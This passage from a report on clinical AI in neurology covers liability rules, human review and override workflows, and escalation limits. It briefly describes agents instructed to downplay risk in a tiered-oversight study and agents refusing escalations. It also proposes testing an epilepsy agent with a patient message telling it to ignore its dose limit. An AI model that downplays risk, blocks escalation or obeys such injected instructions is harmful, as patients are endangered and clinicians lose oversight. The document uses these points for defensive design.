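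The AMA makes a similar argument without using Elish's term. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that physicians shouldn't have to be responsible for preventing clinical AI from harming patients when they don't control so much of how it is developed and used.

### What the AMA wants to change

That argument comes from the AMA's liability brief of 29 October 2026. The brief would assign accountability according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets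 the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

The driver's doctor would still be responsible under this test, because she had the authority to transfer him, the scan was available, and she could have prevented some of the harm. But the test would also cover the manager's email and the developer's knowledge of the fault, which might never come up in a claim against the doctor alone.

The policy AMA delegates adopted on 9 November is more favourable to doctors. Under it, the AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose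 their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for the resulting harm.

The AMA would protect physicians who use a tool as intended. If the driver's hospital bought the software only to send alerts, his doctor didn't use it as intended when she took the absence of an alert as an all-clear. She might get no protection unless the hospital had told her to use it that way.

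A law protecting doctors who decline AI advice is harder to justify if it covers every refusal. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged that fewer than a third of clinicians' responses to the tool's most serious alerts were justified. A doctor who dismisses a correct stroke alert without looking at the scan has been careless, and her patient should be able to argue that in court. Legislators could instead provide that declining AI advice is not in itself evidence of negligence. A court would then judge the refusal by the ordinary standard of care, and a doctor with a good reason would be unlikely to be found negligent.

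The policy is also hard to reconcile with other statements from the AMA and its panelists. At an earlier panel, reported in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker said that physicians who use AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The AMA also wants AI to work under the treating physician's direction. Doctors can reasonably refuse liability for a fault they couldn't have detected, but if they keep the final decision, they should remain liable for making it badly.

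On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, released the proceedings of a joint forum. The announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities. KFF reports that the federation convened a workgroup in October to start drafting recommendations for the boards.

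A change in liability law would not affect the boards' powers. If a new law stopped the driver from suing his doctor, a board could still suspend her licence for never opening the scan, but he would get no money from the suspension. None of these documents changes the law, and the AMA's proposals would protect no one until legislators adopted them.

### What hospitals, developers and patients stand to gain

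The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would move costs from its members to other people. The other parties also have interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well AI performs, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for hospitals to find. That is fair when the fault is in the model, but only the driver's hospital knew that it had changed the scanner.

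AdvaMed, the US trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI in devices. It also opposes extra monitoring after sale that isn't based on a product's actual risk. Developers can reasonably say that they don't choose the scanner, examine the patient or set the number of doctors on duty. If they had to pay for every missed clot, some might withdraw a product that finds more clots than tired doctors do. But only the developer can see the same fault appearing in fifty hospitals, so a rule that exempted it from monitoring would leave patients exposed to that fault.

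The driver needs money for care, an honest explanation and a lawsuit he can afford. Dividing responsibility among three parties may be fairer to the doctor but worse for the driver, who would need experts on emergency medicine, hospital management and software, and each defendant could blame the other two. One remedy is joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full amount from any liable party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares from them. Many US states have restricted it.

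KFF cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in their healthcare if a human did the final review. Those adults may not have expected the reviewer to be immune from liability.

The Medical Protection Society has proposed that Britain treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share liability. This could help both doctors and patients. Under the Act, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The Society's business is defending doctors, so it too has an interest in spreading the cost.

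Only four countries in the World Health Organization's European region had liability standards for errors by AI systems, according to a November 2025 WHO survey cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. Legal uncertainty was the region's leading barrier to adopting AI.

### A developer that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, Michael Abràmoff's company, makes retinal software that gives a clinic without an eye specialist an instruction either to refer the patient or to repeat the test in a year. Unlike most developers, the company accepts liability for the software's diagnosis if the clinic uses the product as its label directs, and it carries malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for taking usable photographs and making the referral. Since 2019, the AMA has held that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept this kind of liability.

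The arrangement is sensible because nobody at the clinic could check the diagnosis. It also gives the developer a financial reason to find its own errors and to keep clinics from using the product on kinds of patients it wasn't tested on.

Stroke software would be much more expensive to insure than software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test may catch what this year's missed, whereas a missed occlusion can disable someone within hours. Suppose a developer's stroke software analyzes 10,000 angiograms a year and misses 60 of the 500 that show an occlusion. If three of those misses lead to damages of $1 million each, the developer would have to add $300 to the price of every scan to cover them. It could reduce that cost by requiring a radiologist to read each scan promptly, but a small hospital might then be unable to use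 the product at night.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes developers easier to sue. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was covered. It exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Cognizant points out that a company that builds AI into a medical device or a patient-support app counts as a manufacturer under the directive.

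If the driver lived in France and the hospital's software fell under the new rules, he would have to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. One missed clot wouldn't show that the software was defective, but a high rate of missed clots on a common scanner might.

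That evidence would be in the developer's files. A court can order the company to disclose it and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the driver shows that his claim is likely to be right and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

Two other rules would help the driver. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a clause leaving medical decisions to doctors would protect the developer less than it did in Alabama. The doctor's negligence also would not reduce what the developer owed the driver, although the developer might try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

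The directive doesn't cover negligence by the doctor or the hospital, which remains a matter for national law. Software that a hospital installed before the date stays under the old rules unless someone substantially changes it later. In most cases, a developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer in the driver's case couldn't use this defence because it had described the fault in an email.

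Missing records may be a more practical obstacle. Cognizant notes that the EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once those duties apply. A family caring for a man who can barely speak may not see a lawyer until after the hospital has deleted the logs.

### The same injury under three arrangements

So far the doctor has made the decision and the software has only supported it. The hospital could also have let the software act under a standing order, in which a stroke specialist decided in advance that patients without a detected occlusion would stay at the local hospital. Or it could have used a fully autonomous service that read the scan and decided about the transfer without a doctor. The table assigns responsibility for the driver's injury according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent it. Responsibility under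 current US law might differ in some of these cases.

| Party | Support only | Standing order | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call doctor | Answers for accepting the result without opening the scan | Answers only for warning signs she should have noticed | Doesn't answer for a decision she had no part in |
| Specialist who signed the order | Not involved | Answers for its criteria and for reviewing it when conditions change | Not involved |
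| Hospital | Answers for the untested scanner and the ignored warning, and pays for its staff's negligence | Answers for the same failures and for letting a missing alert decide | Answers for choosing the service and ignoring the warning |
| Developer | Answers for defects and poor warnings | Answers for defects and poor warnings | Answers for the decision itself, as a doctor would |

If the software only supported the doctor's decision, the hospital deserves the largest share of the blame, because it knew about both the scanner and the fault and could have stopped using the software until someone retested it. The doctor's share depends on how much time she had that night. It is substantial if she had ten quiet minutes, but if she was resuscitating another patient, the hospital should answer for leaving one doctor to do both jobs.

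The specialist who signed the standing order made the decision that harmed the driver, months earlier and for every patient at once. It would be unfair to blame the on-call doctor for a decision she never made. The specialist should have required a radiologist to read each scan promptly, because the evidence supports using stroke software to raise an alert but not to rule out an occlusion. If the manager never told the specialist about the new scanner, much of the responsibility returns to the hospital, but the specialist would still have to explain why the order didn't lapse automatically when the equipment changed.

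Fully autonomous software treats the driver without a doctor's judgement, so its developer can't claim to have supplied only advice. The Cicero Institute's model bill would partly recognise this by establishing a provider–patient relationship when an AI service treats someone who relies on it. The driver could then sue the company much as he would sue a doctor. But Nonalgorithmic reports that the bill caps non-economic damages for companies in its testing programme. These damages cover harms such as pain or losing the ability to talk with one's family, which may be worse for the driver than losing his wages.

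The company would also have to name a physician as medical director, but that physician would not be professionally liable merely because the AI's output was wrong. The driver could receive compensation from the company without any doctor having to explain to him why he stayed at the small hospital. A health service that wants to use such a system should name someone who has to give that explanation and has the power to switch the system off.

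## Building review and override into neurological care

To answer for an AI system, a person has to know what it is allowed to do and be able to stop it. A hospital should arrange both before using the system on patients, because emergency department staff don't have time to work out who is in charge while treating someone.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a method for writing such arrangements down. The team first determines whether the task needs an agent. Among other things, it must show that nobody could lay out the steps in advance and that people could spot a bad course of action before it does harm. It must also state beforehand how much better the agent has to be. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges would have to cut delays by at least 20% over 90 patients.

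The method rules out an agent if a fixed workflow works well enough, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. By that test, alerting a stroke team needs only a classifier and a fixed rule, and no agent should give thrombolysis. Following epilepsy patients between visits is a better use for an agent, because their messages are unpredictable and a clinician can approve each dose change.

If the hospital goes ahead, its workflow needs seven parts:

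- a written list of what the system may do by itself, what it may only propose and what it must never do
- a named person who answers for each permitted action
- the conditions under which the system must escalate a case to a human
- a time limit for the human's reply, with a safe fallback if nobody replies
- a way to stop the system, for one patient or for all of them
- a record of the evidence, the proposal and the decision
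- regular checks of a sample of cases, including some in which the system did nothing

Arora and colleagues' discharge agent may read charts by itself and draft instructions for a clinician, but may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order. They also want explicit stopping conditions, since an agent given only a goal may keep trying indefinitely. Their agent stops if information is still missing from the chart after two hours, and hands the case to the on-call clinician if it runs out of time.

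A clinic also needs a plan for stopping a system. If the clinic switches off an agent that reads messages from 400 patients, somebody has to tell those patients and read the messages instead.

Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two examples on paper. They haven't yet tested the method on a real system.

### A record that a reviewer can use

The log of a language-model agent shows what it did and the reasons it wrote down, but those reasons may leave out the findings that led to the decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system in which a model at each step gives a probability to every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses, instead of making decisions in free text. A separate program then applies fixed rules, for example ordering a test when its probability reaches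 0.5. The system saves the evidence, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can remove one result and run the step again.

One patient had multiple sclerosis and a severe headache. The system first put the probability of bleeding around the brain at 0.79, then lowered that estimate after a normal CT scan. An MRI scan lowered the probability of meningitis from 0.43 to 0.12, and a spinal fluid test raised it to 0.76. Meningitis was the correct diagnosis, and a reviewer could see from the record that the system would probably have missed it without the spinal fluid test.

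Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the past records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for three versions of a language-model agent adapted from MIRA. Decision2Care took about two seconds per case, while the agent versions took more than 90.

The system also rated its confidence in each diagnosis. In one run, 269 cases passed the threshold for going ahead without review, and 265 of those diagnoses were right. The other 277 cases, flagged for review, contained 67 of the 71 errors. A reviewer would have found a mistake in about one flagged case in four, which is often enough to keep her attentive.

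In each of the four confident errors, the system followed a single imaging report. In one, the report called the findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system accepted this although the patient had pancreatitis. The record made the cause easy to find afterwards, but it wouldn't have protected the patient, because nobody would have reviewed that case.

No clinician used the record to make a decision in this study, and only 16 of the 546 patients had one of its two neurological diagnoses. The system recognised all nine cases of meningitis but only three of the seven cases of bleeding around the brain. It reads the radiologist's report, not the scan, so it couldn't help before that report is written. Bao and colleagues also used it to predict deaths, including those after brain haemorrhage. They warn that such predictions may partly reflect earlier decisions to limit care,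 a problem that also affects forecasts in coma.

### Escalation by risk

Some developers want AI agents to check one another first, so that fewer cases reach a doctor. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) arranged language-model agents in three tiers, loosely based on nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of the case and its own confidence, and indicates whether the case should go up a tier. The agents above can accept or refuse the referral. Another AI agent writes the final assessment.

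The system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks, none of which involved treating patients. In another test, six doctors worked through 20 written triage scenarios and averaged 51.8% on their own. The system got 8 right on its own and 12 with the doctors' feedback, which never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Twenty scenarios are too few to show how often feedback would introduce errors in practice.

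A more useful finding is that the system tended to refer cases to a human when its agents were confident, mostly in cases they had rated as high or critical risk. Neurology needs the same rule for high-risk decisions. An agent may be 95% sure that a patient should have thrombolysis, but a doctor should still decide, because the remaining 5% includes fatal haemorrhages.

Letting agents refuse escalations is more worrying. Second-tier agents rejected 15% of the cases escalated to them, and the third-tier agent rejected about 30%. If all the agents run on the same model, they may share a blind spot. When Kim and colleagues told some agents to play down risks, the system's safety score fell, though it held up better than two rival systems. A hospital could reasonably let any agent escalate a case, but it should require a human to close the escalation.

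### The stroke patient at night

For the 71-year-old woman in the night-time stroke case, the workflow could begin at home while her husband waits for the ambulance. In *StrokeGuard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a phone-based system that guides an untrained relative through the usual check of face, arms and speech.

StrokeGuard keeps the assessment separate from the help it gives. If a relative asks how far away to hold the phone, or whether a crooked smile would be serious, a support agent answers but can't record a finding or move to the next step. In a sample dialogue without this separation, an agent mistook such a question for an observation and recorded a facial abnormality before the patient had smiled. If the video fails at one step, the relative can describe what they see, and the report to the hospital labels it as a description.

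Yang and colleagues tested the system with 12 volunteers, who assessed an actor playing the patient. Those who used the system finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for those who used a paper form, and they rated the experience higher on a scale the researchers had devised. The study did not measure whether the assessments were correct.

The hospital's list of permissions might look like this. The hospital, its rules and the time limits below are invented.

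| Action | Permission | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the scan up the reading list and alert the stroke team to a possible blocked artery | At once | Head of radiology |
| Send the images to the thrombectomy hospital and ask the ambulance service to hold a vehicle | At once; staff can release the vehicle | Head of the emergency department |
| Fill in the time she was last well | Proposes; the physician confirms it with the husband | Emergency physician |
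| Order thrombolysis | Drafts the order; nothing happens until the physician signs | Emergency physician |
| Order the transfer | Proposes; the physician approves | Emergency physician |
| Close an alert or report that no artery is blocked | Never | Radiologist, who reads every scan |

The system calls the stroke neurologist as soon as the patient goes for her scan, so that most of the waiting overlaps with necessary work. If the neurologist doesn't answer within three minutes, the system calls a second one. After another three minutes, it calls the stroke doctor on duty at the thrombectomy hospital, by ordinary phone in case the video link has failed. If nobody has answered after nine minutes, the emergency physician decides, using the guideline's criteria and the information on the screen.

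Neither giving the drug nor withholding it would be a safe automatic default, so when the time limit expires, the decision has to pass to a person in the building. If the physician is resuscitating somebody else, the nurse in charge calls another doctor, who must be named on the rota in advance. If nobody responds about the ambulance, it stays by default, because releasing it later does little harm, although another patient may have to wait for it.

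The physician can silence the software for one patient, and the head of radiology can switch it off for the whole hospital. When it is off, the screen has to show that it is off, and the radiographer phones the radiologist about every suspected stroke. Otherwise staff might take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no stroke.

Now suppose the system finds no reason in her records to withhold thrombolysis and drafts the order. The physician asks the husband about recent operations, and he says she had spinal surgery at another hospital ten days ago. The physician rejects the draft, the neurologist agrees, and the patient goes for thrombectomy without the drug. This override is correct, and it should also lead to a change in the software, which should report "no operations found in this hospital's records" instead of "eligible".

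On another night, the software flags a blocked artery, but the patient's arm has started to move again. The physician decides it was a false alarm and cancels the transfer. He is mistaken, since symptoms can improve for a while even though the artery is still blocked. Under the hospital's rules, a dismissed alert goes straight to the radiologist, who sees the blockage and calls the physician. The transfer goes ahead 20 minutes late.

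A physician who fails to override a wrong order can seem to be working efficiently. The dose of alteplase, a common thrombolysis drug, is 0.9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The system drafts an order for 74 milligrams because an old record lists the woman's weight as 82 kilograms. She now weighs 61 kilograms, so the right dose is 55 milligrams. The physician signs without checking, and the nurse injects a third too much. To prevent this, the order could show the source and age of each figure, as StrokeGuard's report does for its findings, and the system could block the physician's signature until a nurse has weighed the patient on a bed scale.

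### An epilepsy clinic between visits

A hypothetical clinic has 400 patients, a neurologist and an epilepsy nurse qualified to prescribe. Every week, an AI agent asks each patient about seizures, missed tablets, mood, new medicines and pregnancy. The neurologist has signed a standing order for adults who take levetiracetam, a widely used epilepsy drug.

The order lets the agent send its questions, remind people to take their tablets and book blood tests without asking anyone. It may propose raising or lowering the daily dose by 500 milligrams, at most once a fortnight, as long as the dose stays between 1,000 and 3,000 milligrams. The nurse approves or rejects each proposal and answers for that choice, while the neurologist answers for the order. The agent may never change a prescription itself, tell a patient to stop a drug, or propose a lower dose merely because the seizure diary is empty.

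If a patient reports a seizure that is still going after five minutes, the agent tells the family to call an ambulance and pages the neurologist on duty. It reports suicidal thoughts to the same neurologist immediately and a pregnancy the same day. If a patient hasn't replied for two weeks, the nurse phones, because he may be doing well or may be in hospital.

The nurse has two working days to answer a proposal. If she doesn't answer in time, the dose stays the same and the proposal passes to the neurologist. Keeping the dose is a reasonable fallback for most patients, but a bad one when it is doing harm. Proposals prompted by side effects or failing kidneys therefore go to the neurologist on duty, who has to answer that day.

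One patient, a warehouse worker, reports two seizures in a fortnight. He says he is taking his tablets, and the agent proposes increasing the dose from 1,000 to 1,500 milligrams. The nurse phones him and learns that he has moved to night shifts and often sleeps through his evening dose. She rejects the increase and changes when he takes the drug. The agent had asked the right question, but the patient was more willing to admit the problem to someone he knew.

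The neurologist later makes the opposite mistake. An older woman takes levetiracetam, which the kidneys clear from the body, and a blood test shows that her kidney function has dropped sharply. The agent proposes lowering her dose from 2,000 to 1,500 milligrams. The neurologist rejects the proposal because she hasn't had a seizure for two years and he doesn't want to disturb a treatment that works. The drug builds up, and ten days later she is drowsy and falls. After this, the clinic has a pharmacist review every rejected safety proposal on the next working day.

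In a third case, the agent proposes raising a man's dose from 1,500 to 2,000 milligrams. His wife has written to the clinic's general inbox that he has been angry and withdrawn since the last increase, a known side effect of the drug. The agent can't read that inbox. The nurse can, but on a Friday afternoon she approves the increase along with eleven other proposals without checking it, and he gets worse. The clinic could give the agent access to the inbox and make the nurse open each proposal separately. It should also ask whether she has enough time, since reviewing 30 proposals a month at ten minutes each would take her five hours.

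### Leaving a step to the doctor

Shahar Shelly, head of neurology at Rambam hospital in Haifa, has tried to stop doctors from approving a system's output without thinking. He developed Shaked, which gathers information from several sources for doctors in the emergency department. According to the Israeli news site ynet, he believes such a system should deliberately leave gaps in its reasoning for the doctor to fill. He fears that doctors will lose skills, and compares this to the effect of relying on a navigation app.

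The article appeared in partnership with the hospital and gives no performance results. It says that such a system is tested on past cases before being used in daily work, but doesn't say which steps Shaked leaves out.

Shelly also said that people make far more mistakes than such systems do. If he is right, every gap gives the doctor a chance to introduce an error. His main justification for the gaps is that people want to stay in control of their lives. Gaps make most sense where the clinician can find out something that the system can't. In the epilepsy clinic, the software could hide the proposed dose until the nurse had entered why she thought the seizures had returned. She would have to consider missed tablets, poor sleep or an infection before she saw the dose. In the stroke case, the physician could enter whether the deficit is disabling for this patient. He has to judge that anyway,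 so the gap would add no time.

Shelly pointed out that a radiologist who disagrees with an automated reading of a chest X-ray already has to explain why. Such a rule produces a useful record of overrides, but it makes agreement the easier choice and could strengthen automation bias. In high-stakes cases, a fairer rule would require a short reason, such as "scan opened, blockage seen", whether the clinician agrees or disagrees.

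Rambam's head of digital technology expects that once safety limits are in place, people will stop checking systems that summarise information. If they do, nobody would catch information that the summaries leave out.

### Hospitals with few specialists

These workflows require a qualified reviewer, who may not be available in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays at sites with no trained reader. A patient may be sent for further tests or sent home without a clinician looking at the image. Nobody tells her that software read it or how often the software is wrong, and she has no formal way to ask for a human opinion.

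Brown and Yamoah propose three minimum requirements. Patients should be told, perhaps by a health worker, that an AI system is involved, in their own language and in a form they can follow. A patient or clinician should be able to have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it. The explanation should suit the person receiving it. Brown and Yamoah want hospitals to check for the override before buying a system, since it is difficult to add later.

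The proposal rests on existing literature and three examples, none of them neurological. Brown and Yamoah leave open whether poorly resourced clinics could provide the override. The proposal is also unlikely to help patients whom the software has wrongly cleared, because they have no reason to ask for a review.

In a hypothetical district hospital's epilepsy service, technicians record 100 EEGs a week, and a neurologist in the capital has time to read 30. If she must sign every report, the queue grows by 70 patients a week and reaches 700 after ten weeks. Mandatory review would leave most of these patients without service.

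Suppose instead that software marks 25 of the 100 EEGs as abnormal or uncertain. The neurologist reads those and five chosen at random from the 75 that the software calls normal. All 100 patients get a result that week, though nobody has checked 70 of the EEGs. Each of those 70 reports should say that software produced it and that a normal EEG doesn't rule out epilepsy. The local clinician can still treat a patient whose family describes convincing seizures, and can ask the neurologist to read that patient's EEG next.

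Only the shortage justifies this arrangement, so the hospital should review it whenever the neurologist gets more time or a colleague.

### Widening and narrowing authority

The epilepsy clinic might eventually want to let its agent make small dose increases without approval. As with Utah's prescription renewals, a high approval rate would be weak evidence of safety. The clinic would do better to have an outside specialist judge a sample of the agent's proposals and the nurse's overrides, using what happened to the patients afterwards. If the results were good, it could run a trial comparing the new arrangement with the old one, starting with a single increase in patients it can confirm are taking their tablets.

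The sample has to include patients for whom the agent proposed nothing. Suppose that 2% of them needed a change that the agent overlooked. If the clinic checks 20 such patients a month, the chance of finding at least one overlooked patient is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

It would need to check about 150 patients, or seven to eight months' worth, to have a 95% chance. A clinic that widened the agent's authority after one clean month would have very little evidence for doing so.

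Reducing an AI system's authority should be much quicker than expanding it. Anyone named in the workflow should be able to do it immediately, without first proving that the system caused harm. Good reasons include a missed escalation, a new scanner or EEG recorder, a different group of patients, or the departure of the only person who could review the output. A sudden rise in overrides deserves investigation, as does a fall to almost none, which may mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking its output.

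Staff should also return the system to closer supervision after a model update until they have re-tested it. Arora and colleagues want the tests to cover accuracy, every limit on the system's authority, and every condition for escalation. The epilepsy clinic could keep 200 old cases for these tests, including 40 that the agent must escalate. If the old version escalated all 40 and the new one escalates 38, the clinic should reject the update, even if the new version's dose proposals are better on average. Some test cases should include a message containing instructions to the agent, such as a patient's demand that it ignore the upper limit.

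Confidence thresholds also need re-testing when the underlying model changes. Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care with each of two other models, and its accuracy hardly changed (85.9% and 87.2%). But a new model could be just as accurate and still assign higher confidence to its wrong answers, so the old threshold would let more of those errors through without review.

Hospitals can't rely on developers to publish such tests. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 AI agents in use, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety evaluations. A purchase contract should therefore require the developer to announce each update in advance and keep the old version available. If a developer changes the model without warning, the clinic can withdraw the agent's permission to propose doses and have the nurse read the patients' replies herself until the tests are finished.
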